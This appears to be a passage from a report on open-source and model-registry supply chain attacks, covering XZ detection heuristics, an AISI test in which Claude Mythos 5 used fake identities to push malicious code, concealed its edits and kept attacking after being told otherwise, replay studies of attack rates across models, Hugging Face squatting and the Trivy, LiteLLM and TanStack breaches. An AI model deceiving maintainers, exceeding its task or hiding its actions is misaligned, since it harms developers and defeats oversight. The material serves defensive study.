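Nealon searched for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining a project. The unrestricted search found 40 people. Nealon kept those who had done so within 24 months of their first contribution, which left 19. Removing people who had first contributed more than four years earlier left seven, and removing records with a zero or negative waiting time left four. One of them was Jia Tan, and Nealon investigated the other three:

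| Contributor | Time from first contribution to first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 43 | The project's new principal maintainer, who had met the previous one in person |
| B | 7 months | 7 | A long-standing contributor whose earlier work used an email address not linked to the current account |
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 | The attacker |
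| C | 20 months | 3 | A contributor whose corporate email address had the same domain as the maintainer's |

By these measures, Contributor A was more suspicious than Jia Tan. Contributor A started merging without review much sooner and did it almost twice as often. A healthy handover to a new maintainer can look like a takeover, since in both cases a newcomer quickly takes on most of the work.

Nealon considers the search suitable for detecting possible social engineering because it flagged only 0.2% of the people examined. A list of four names is certainly short enough to check by hand. But three of the 1,995 people other than Jia Tan were false alarms, a rate of about 0.15%, and that would be a problem in a wider search. Suppose someone applied the same search to a million contributors, of whom ten were attackers, and it caught all ten:

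share of flagged people who are attackers = 10 / (10 + 0.0015 × 999,990) ≈ 0.7%

The list would include about 1,500 genuine contributors along with the ten attackers. The real error rate could well be higher, because Nealon chose the limits after seeing the results and already knew who the attacker was. The data also included only one known attacker, so the study can't show what share of attackers the search would find.

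Welsh and colleagues tried to combine technical and social signals by examining XZ's code changes, GitHub discussions and mailing list from 2008 to 2025. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file in each commit, compared with 47 for Collin. The largest changes came around the time the backdoor went in. Jia Tan's influence across the code also peaked around the times of the malicious changes, some of which arrived at unusual hours.

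None of these signals is strong alone. Jia Tan's changes varied greatly in size, so a few very large ones could account for much of the difference in the averages. Welsh and colleagues point out that Jia Tan also sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours.

They also grouped Jia Tan's GitHub posts by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone. The posts separated best into two groups, which they take as a sign that two people may have shared the account. This evidence is weak, because the method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and one person might write differently when reporting a bug than when arguing about a deadline.

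They therefore propose looking for several signals that change together. Their system would select files for closer inspection as follows:

*S*<sub>selected</sub> = *S*<sub>R</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>I</sub>

*S*<sub>R</sub> is the set of files connected with a marked change in how developers deal with each other, and *S*<sub>I</sub> is the set of files over which one developer has gained a lot of influence. The symbol ∩ means that a file must be in both sets. Requiring both should produce fewer false alarms than either test alone, but someone would first have to work out what behaviour is normal in each project. The proposal is based on the XZ case alone, so there is no estimate of how often the system would wrongly flag a genuine newcomer.

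Closer inspection of the code may not settle the matter either. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 meeting where researchers discussed supply chain security with 12 participants from six US government agencies. The participants found it hard to judge the intent behind a change, because a contributor who plants a well-known type of programming error can plausibly call it a mistake. One participant thought reviewers were still good at noticing that someone had deliberately made code hard to read, even when they couldn't work out what it did.

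In Nealon's three false alarms, evidence such as a meeting in person or a known employer made the contributors more credible, and the code itself could not have provided that evidence. This suggests that a project could use such searches to decide when to look for it, ideally before giving someone the right to publish. But many honest volunteers use pseudonyms or have no employer who can vouch for them, and a project that treated every flag as an accusation could drive away people it relies on.

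### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, as Jia Tan's supporters had pressured Collin. Nobody had told it to do this. AISI describes the incident in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026).

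AISI asked AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. It tested seven models in 122 runs, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had also turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

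In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public project and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to urge a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

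The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but its incident report warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

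Human review worked here because the agent was still an outsider whose code needed approval. Jia Tan was able to release the XZ backdoor without approval because the project had already granted that right.

The task partly explains the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, but it hadn't specifically forbidden social engineering either.

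### Replaying the attack with other models

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. In October 2026, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* introduced a technical study of this question. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work, at the point just before it had submitted the malicious code. This time a simulator with no internet access produced all the responses.

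The researchers edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and against the rules, but it continued attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

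A simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

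They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it held back:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
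| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might have attacked more often if the obstacles had been smaller.

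The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may behave well mainly when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the better results to improved alignment, meaning that the models more reliably act as intended. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

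The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. An earlier AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate of 29%. It also tested the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks with a clearer instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

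### What the test shows about cost and scale

The AISI incident shows that one agent can take on several roles for which the XZ attackers used separate identities. It wrote the code, invented the supporters and responded when someone objected, all within four days and without a person directing each step. An attacker could run many such agents at once, and the agents could build on each other's work. One agent in the test posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

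This could make false contributors much cheaper to run, but the incident doesn't show by how much, because AISI's incident report gives no cost per attempt and the real maintainer rejected the code. The 60% rate in the simulations measures how often Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code, and is weak evidence of how often real maintainers would accept it. Some simulated attacks also stopped early because the agent could not open an email or GitHub account.

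Mythos 5 also skipped the slowest part of the XZ attack, the long period of useful work that earned Jia Tan the project's trust. GPT-6 Astra came closer to this in the simulations, sometimes submitting harmless contributions before malicious ones. The simulations were limited to 200 turns, far too short to test whether an agent could earn a maintainer's trust over months or years.

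## False identities on model registries

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than a year before publishing a release. On a model registry, an attacker can often get a trusted-looking name much faster by registering a company's name before the company does, copying a well-known model's page, or taking over a name that its owner has given up. An attacker with a stolen access token can publish under the owner's real name. Most of the public evidence on these attacks comes from Hugging Face.

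### How Hugging Face assigns names and badges

In a full model name such as openai/privacy-filter, the namespace (here, "openai") can belong to a single user or to an organisation. An organisation is an account that several people share, and it does not have to belong to a real company.

In *Organization Verification*, a forum thread opened by the user abdusahmbzuai, Hugging Face explains that anyone can create an organisation and give it any name. Another user in the thread had found strangers using their company's name and logos. Hugging Face suggested that the company could create an organisation under a slightly different name and have it verified, have Hugging Face ask the current owner to hand over the name, or make a legal complaint.

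An organisation can earn a "Verified" badge by showing that it controls a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had one. Because so many honest organisations lacked the badge, users had little reason to treat its absence as a warning.

Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* describes several ways for people to join an organisation. An administrator can invite them or, if the organisation accepts requests, approve people who ask to join from its page. The administrator can also enter the company's web domain. Anyone whose verified email address ends in that domain can then join "with one click", according to the wording that a user quotes in *Access control for organization with verified name*. The administrator needs a matching address too, so an impostor without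 a company email account cannot use this setting but can still add members through invitations and requests.

A program that loads a model by name gets less information than a person looking at the model's page. In *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, the security company Protect AI points out that the program gets no sign of whether the organisation is verified.

| What the model's page shows | Who controls it | Does a program that loads the model by name use it? |
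|---|---|---|
| Namespace and model name | Whoever registered them | Yes |
| Verified badge | Hugging Face, after a domain check | No |
| Model card (the description of the model) | The publisher, who can copy another model's text | No |
| Downloads, likes and trending rank | Anyone who fetches the files or opens accounts can raise them | No |

The name therefore matters a lot, especially since loading some models also runs code that their publisher supplied. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk.

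### Employees who joined a false company organisation

In 2023 Adrian Wood, a security researcher who publishes as 5stars217 (2023), registered Hugging Face organisations in the names of companies that had no official presence there. Wood, who looks for flaws in companies' systems through security tests and bug bounties, originally planned to upload malicious models under the companies' names and wait for someone to download them.

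Before that could happen, engineers from the companies found the organisations and asked to join. Wood let them in with permission to upload models, and some did, both publicly and privately. As the owner, Wood could read and change all of these models. This happened repeatedly, with different companies.

Most supply chain attacks reach victims through something the victims download. Here the employees handed over their company's models themselves, so an attacker could steal a private model without malware, or alter it and wait for the company to load it again. Wood found this much easier than persuading people to try an unfamiliar model, because the company already used and trusted its own.

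MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as AML.CS0027. It classes the case as an exercise, not a criminal incident, and divides it into 16 steps. Some steps describe what happened, such as employees joining the false organisations and uploading private models. Others describe what an attacker could have done next, such as stealing the company's intellectual property or making its models give false information, but the record does not show that anyone suffered these harms.

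In a follow-up article, *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Wood calls the false organisation the most effective way they have found to get people to use a malicious model. This is partly because the owner of an organisation can invite anyone at the company, and the invitation email comes from Hugging Face itself. An employee who checks the sender's address will find that it is genuine. As with the Slack workspace in the axios case, the attacker relies on people's trust in a real service.

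The Verified badge did little to stop this. For most of the project, Wood did not know the badge existed, and its absence did not seem to change how employees behaved. Passkeys would not have helped either, because employees were logging in to the real Hugging Face with their own accounts.

One company's security team detected an early version of Wood's malware running where the company trained its models. The investigator suggested that the activity might be a normal part of training, and the team did not pursue it further.

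These accounts come from one researcher, who does not report how many organisations they registered, how many employees joined or how many ignored the invitations. The accounts show that the method can work at several companies, but they give no success rate.

### A copy of an OpenAI model that reached first place

In late April 2026, OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter. *Hugging Face* (2026), The Hacker News' collection of reports about the platform, gives the genuine repository's name as openai/privacy-filter. By 7 May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was one of the most prominent on Hugging Face. It used the same model name, and only the namespace showed that OpenAI had not published it.

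The security company HiddenLayer found the copy and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to a genuine OpenAI document, but changed the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run a file from it. On Windows, that file installed malware that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently.

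The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. The download figure featured in news headlines does not mean that the attackers infected 244,000 computers.

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, by default a configuration file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. The count includes requests that ask only for information about the file and do not fetch its contents, so someone could add to a model's count without ever receiving the malicious file in it. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, repeat downloads by the same user are also counted each time. Publishers can get anonymised records that would let them count separate users, but only as an extra on the most expensive plan.

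The relation between downloads and infections looks roughly like this:

infected computers = *D* × *p* × *r*

The number of infections depends on the number of downloads, the number of separate, real users per download, and the share of those users who ran the file on Windows. Only the download count is public. If one download in a hundred came from a separate person and one in ten of those people ran the file on Windows, 244,000 downloads would mean 244 infections. These shares are illustrative, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

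HiddenLayer considers the downloads and likes "almost certainly artificially inflated". The download rate alone is suspicious, at nearly four per second for 18 hours. The likes are stronger evidence. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had a name made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern.

Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. The repositories had names based on those of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and they contained nearly the same malicious file. The attackers had therefore been active on the platform for about two weeks before HiddenLayer described the OpenAI copy. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attackers' servers had delivered malware connected to a malicious npm package. It thinks the two campaigns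 may be linked, which would mean that the same people were attacking both package and model registries.

Inflated download and like counts influence people in much the same way as the fake supporters who pressed XZ's maintainer to accept help. The counts suggest that many others have already looked at the project and approved of it. This weakness was publicly known well before 2026. Wood's slides for a 2023 conference talk, *You sound … confused, anyways*, list easily inflated counts among the features that make Hugging Face attractive to attackers.

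Registries for AI agents have the same problem. An agent's skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that lets it do a new kind of task. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned skill on ClawdHub (now ClawHub), a registry for the agent now called OpenClaw. According to MITRE, the skill's text led the agent to run a command that only contacted O'Reilly's server and warned the user. Sixteen users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. In the title of his account, O'Reilly calls it the registry's most downloaded skill, so a top rank there was poor evidence of how many people had really tried a skill. An attacker can also use a skill to deceive the agent as well as the user. Once the user has trusted the publisher, the agent may follow the skill's text without asking the user again.

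### How common lookalike names are

Researchers from two Chinese universities and their colleagues measured how often names on Hugging Face imitate others, and presented the results in June 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending datasets. They also examined 127,011 organisations, about 20 times as many as the 2023 study counted.

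| | Examined | Suspected imitations | Share of suspects with signs of harm or intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful traits |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging by a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The 1,574 suspects were about 0.15% of the models, and 10.4% of the suspects is roughly 164 models. The number of suspects is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attacks. Many developers publish modified versions of popular models and keep most of the original name, so a similar name is often innocent. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they do not show that datasets are more dangerous than models.

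Such a survey can miss the most effective attacks. The attackers copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter just after its release, when the original might not have been among the 100 most downloaded models, and the copy contained no misspellings. Wood's organisations also used companies' correct names. If a company has no organisation of its own, a search for imitations has nothing to compare them with.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* suggested in 2023 that squatting could be a greater risk for models than for ordinary packages, because each new leading model creates new openings for squatters. Users looking for a days-old release do not yet know what its page should look like or which organisation should own it. The copy of Privacy Filter fits this explanation well.

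### Names that their owners gave up

An attacker can also take over a name that programs already use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. An attacker can register that name and create a model with the same name as the old one, so that programs still requesting the old model can receive the attacker's instead.

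If the owner simply deletes everything, those programs stop working until the attacker's model appears. Their developers may notice the failure and look for a replacement. A transfer is more dangerous because nothing fails:

1. A company moves its models to a new organisation, perhaps because another company has bought it. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones.
2. The company deletes the old organisation. The redirect still works, so users have no reason to update their programs.
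3. An attacker registers the old organisation's name and uploads a model with the same name as before.
4. Hugging Face now delivers the attacker's model in place of the redirect.

The attacker deceives developers through a name they chose to use when it belonged to someone they trusted. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the original owner, who may have done nothing more than tidy up an old account.

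Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, it searched the available models for ones whose owners had deleted their accounts. It registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to Unit 42's servers. When Vertex AI ran the model, the researchers gained access to the container it was running in. Google had limited what that container could reach, which reduced the damage an attacker could do.

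The same test worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the service running the model. Those permissions would have given an attacker a foothold in a customer's cloud account. The researchers removed the malicious code from their models after both tests.

Vertex AI had shown a green check mark beside the models. The mark meant that Google had confirmed the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily have thought Google had verified the publisher. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. This gives attackers less time, but the scan could still miss a name that someone re-registers within hours of its deletion.

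Unit 42 also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, and references to reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Some references were in example notebooks or programs' default settings, where a developer might use them without having chosen the model. Unit 42 reported no criminal use of the method.

A program that requests an exact revision of a model is much safer, because the attacker's new repository does not contain that revision and the request fails. Unit 42 also recommends that companies check important models and keep their own copies, so that a change on Hugging Face cannot affect them.

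The security company Checkmarx describes a related problem in *AI Model Confusion*. Developers often store a model on their own computer and have their program load it from a short path made up of a folder name and a model name. This path has the same form as a Hugging Face namespace and model name. If the program later runs on a computer without that folder, the widely used Transformers library can instead download whatever a stranger has published under that name on Hugging Face.

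Checkmarx found the mistake in example code from a Fortune 500 company, which fixed it within a day. To keep attackers from using common folder names, Checkmarx registered several of them, including "checkpoints". Hugging Face temporarily locked it out of an account over these registrations. Other users already owned some of the remaining names, but Checkmarx found no malicious activity under them. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the library to load only local files.

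### Stolen and leaked tokens

An attacker who steals a token with write access to a model's repository can change the genuine model, even under a namespace with a Verified badge. A user who checks the page, namespace and badge will find nothing wrong.

What a thief can do with a stolen token depends on its type. On Hugging Face, a read token gives access to everything its owner can see, and a write token also allows changes to anything its owner can change. Owners can limit a third type, the fine-grained token, to particular models or organisations. A thief with a read token could download a company's private models but could not poison them.

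Developers often expose tokens by accident, for example by publishing code that contains them. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for secrets, reports 114 Hugging Face tokens per million commits (saved sets of code changes) on its reference page *Hugging Face user access token*. The figure does not separate working tokens from expired ones, or write tokens from read tokens, so it does not measure how many models an attacker could have changed.

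Anyone who finds a leaked token can report it to Hugging Face, which disables it and emails the owner. The reporting service returns the same response whether or not the token exists, so attackers cannot use it to test stolen tokens. This process works only if an honest person finds the token before an attacker does.

A thief can also disguise who made a change. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that the software recording changes to a model accepts any author name. A thief with a contributor's token could therefore make a poisoned file look like the work of the laboratory's best-known researcher. Hugging Face lets authors sign their changes and marks those with a valid signature as "Verified". The organisation badge uses the same word to show that a company controls a domain, but on a signed change it means that the signature matches a key in the author's profile.

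Stealing a token is still easier than breaking into the registry. Someone broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### What Hugging Face has changed

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malicious code, using its own tools and those of partners such as Protect AI. It has also added controls over members and tokens. In June 2026, it announced service accounts, which belong to an organisation and are meant for automated systems, so a build pipeline no longer has to use an employee's personal token (Hugging Face, 2026). A month later, it introduced ready-made sets of token permissions (Hugging Face, *Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes further settings for paying organisations.

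| Control | Who can use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of uploaded files | All users benefit | A clean file can come from an impostor, and scans can miss malicious code. |
| Presets for fine-grained tokens | Individual users | A user can still choose full access. |
| Rules requiring fine-grained tokens or an administrator's approval | Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans | The default setting still accepts broad tokens. |
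| Service accounts | Enterprise organisations | A pipeline can still leak its token. |
| Compulsory two-factor login | Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans | Someone with a stolen token does not need to log in. |
| Approval of new members with matching email addresses | Paying organisations with a verified domain | It does not affect a false organisation, where the attacker approves members. |
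| A list of models that employees may download | Enterprise organisations | Someone has to review the models and keep the list current. |

Most of these controls help a real organisation protect its own namespace but do little against someone who registers a false one. The organisations most likely to lack an official presence are also unlikely to be paying for an enterprise plan.

Wood proposed requiring an email address at the matching domain before someone could create an organisation in a company's name. That would have stopped the false organisations in the 2023 exercise, but Hugging Face would need to decide which names belong to companies, and many volunteer groups that publish models have no domain of their own. The check would also show only that someone controls a domain. The attackers who deceived chalk's maintainer controlled npmjs.help, and an attacker with a domain resembling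 a company's could try to get a badge for a lookalike organisation. Wood's suggestion that invitation emails show who sent them would be easier to adopt, and would let employees see that a stranger was inviting them to their own company's page.

Hugging Face could prevent the reuse of abandoned names by never giving them to a new owner, but a growing number of names would then be unusable, including names that people registered and never published under. It could instead reserve only the names that had held models or that programs still requested, which would cover the dangerous cases and leave most names free. Unit 42 discussed its findings with Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, and wrote when it published them that the risk still existed.

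Companies can close some of these gaps without waiting for the registry to act. A company can register its own name even if it has no plans to publish models, and link to the official organisation on an internal page so that employees can check invitations against it. If the company later moves its models elsewhere, it can keep the old organisation open but empty, because deleting the account would make the name available to attackers.

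## How one stolen credential spreads through build pipelines

A build runner is usually a better target than a maintainer's laptop. A laptop holds one person's passwords and tokens, while a runner may hold the tokens that publish a whole project, as well as keys to its source code, cloud accounts and live systems. According to Sygnia, a company that helps victims recover from attacks, an ordinary intruder has to work through a network machine by machine, but someone with a runner's credentials can log in to all of these systems directly (IntelFusions, *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems*, 2026).

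Runners also routinely run other people's code. To test and build a project, a runner downloads and executes its libraries and tools such as security scanners, often many times a day with nobody watching. Some pipelines also build changes that strangers have proposed. Wessman and Burellier could refuse to install an update during a fake meeting, but a pipeline installs whatever its configuration names, so an attacker who can alter any of that code doesn't have to persuade anyone.

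Many build services give each job a fresh runner and erase it afterwards. This keeps malware from staying on the runner, but the malware can still copy a token in seconds. Vanderlee and Carrera therefore recommend combining single-use runners with a network rule that blocks connections to unapproved addresses, which makes it harder for malware to send out stolen secrets.

### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

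Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their pipelines, some through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a tracker kept by a researcher at the security company Wiz, attributes the theft to a GitHub account that exploited the flaw on 27 February. Many other reports blamed hackerbot-claw, an automated program that searches GitHub for vulnerable projects, but the tracker rejects this.

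The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the attackers kept some of their access. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action to malicious code. They also moved all seven tags of setup-trivy, a related step that installs the scanner. Pipelines that requested a version they had used for years now received the attackers' code. The attackers also used a hijacked service account to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

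The malicious build step collected the runner's secrets and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers had copied the original commit authors, dates and messages onto their altered code, and they sent the stolen data to a web address with Aqua's name misspelled. These disguises could have misled someone who inspected the project or its network traffic, but the pipelines would have run the code without them.

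Aqua Security says its team contained the attack in about three hours, but that trivy-action users remained at risk until 05:40 UTC the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attackers moved the tags.

Estimates of the attack's reach vary with what they count. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) found that only a small number of the foundation's projects used trivy-action. The security company CloudSEK counted about 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines across the software industry in its *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026). A pipeline could lose secrets only if it ran during the attack and held secrets the scanner could reach.

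LiteLLM appears to be one of the projects that lost secrets. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, attackers uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI. Soon afterwards they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a malicious start-up file. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. The two run the company behind the library.

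- The pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it could receive a malicious one.
- Tests, security scans and releases shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and container registries.

A scanner needs permission to read a project's code, but not to publish it. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing tokens in a separate environment, the malicious scanner could still have run without finding them.

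Dholakia and Jaff present this as their "understanding" of the attack and do not name the version of Trivy involved. LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant security team to confirm the source. LiteLLM's pipeline ran on the build service CircleCI rather than GitHub Actions, so the attack more likely came through a malicious copy of the scanner itself than through the moved tags.

| Link in the chain | How well established it is | What made it possible |
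|---|---|---|
| Late February: attackers take a token from Trivy's pipeline. | Aqua Security confirmed it. | A configuration fault |
| 1–19 March: they keep some access. | Aqua Security confirmed it, but the exact method is uncertain. | Incomplete replacement of credentials |
| 19 March: they move the tags and publish a malicious scanner. | Aqua Security confirmed it. | The surviving credentials |
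| 19–24 March: LiteLLM's pipeline runs malicious Trivy code and exposes its PyPI token. | LiteLLM inferred it. | An unspecified version, and a token the scanner could read |
| 24 March: two malicious LiteLLM versions appear on PyPI. | LiteLLM confirmed it. | Probably the token from the previous step |

None of these steps required the attackers to deceive a maintainer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) initially suggested that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. That is consistent with the later explanation if the attackers used a stolen publishing token. They uploaded both versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

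LiteLLM says the malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. But it advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying a version to check whether they received a malicious copy. LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages by 16:00. A user-contributed script for searching build records covers 08:00 to 12:44 UTC by default, so a company that relied on it alone could miss installs from the last three hours of the period LiteLLM gives.

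Other projects had five days to respond between the moved tags and the LiteLLM release. The Trivy team published warning signs and safe versions on 20 March. If the inferred link is correct and the theft had happened by then, LiteLLM could have prevented the release by replacing every credential the scanner could read. Updating Trivy alone would have left the stolen token working.

### The criminal group TeamPCP

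The malware in the Trivy attack contained the name TeamPCP. Aqua Security warns that someone else could have planted the name to mislead investigators, but considers the attribution plausible because the tools and servers resemble those in TeamPCP's earlier attacks. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to the same TeamPCP campaign.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that the group targets widely used developer and security tools and takes cloud tokens and other keys from their users. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sells stolen data or works with ransomware and extortion groups. In some cases, it also tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a victim's network.

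Wiz investigated the aftermath of several of the thefts and found that the attackers tested whether the stolen keys worked, then began surveying the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. A company that waits for clear evidence of misuse before replacing its keys may therefore replace them too late.

On 27 August 2026, Australian police announced the arrest of two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they believe to be members of the group. The men face 14 charges between them, according to *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026), and the accusations have yet to be tested in court. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes the campaign as the longest-running series of software supply chain attacks ever. Police estimate losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

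### TanStack: a release without a stolen npm token

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. By May 2026, its packages used trusted publishing, so attackers had no stored npm token to steal. On 11 May, an attacker nevertheless published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

The attack depended on a build cache, which stores downloaded libraries so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how malicious code got from a stranger's proposal into the release job:

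1. **An outsider's code ran.** At about 10:49 UTC, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack Router. One of the project's automatic jobs built proposed code to measure the size of the result. It used a GitHub setting called pull_request_target, which runs a job within the project's own environment even when the proposal comes from a stranger.
2. **The code altered the cache.** By 11:29, it had placed malicious files in a cache that the release job also used. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the files remained in the cache.
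3. **A maintainer started a release.** At 19:15, a maintainer accepted someone else's harmless change. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files and ran them.
4. **The code used the job's identity.** The release job had permission to request a short-lived token for publishing to npm. The malicious code took that token from the runner's memory and published the first set of packages at 19:20. A second release job published another set at 19:26.

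According to TanStack, the attack needed all three faults: running a stranger's code in the project's environment, sharing a cache with the release job, and letting any code in that job use its publishing identity.

The person who wrote the size-measuring job had seen part of the danger, so they gave it read-only access to the project's code and kept it separate from a job with more rights. But GitHub didn't apply the read-only restriction to the cache, so the size-measuring job could still change what the release job would run.

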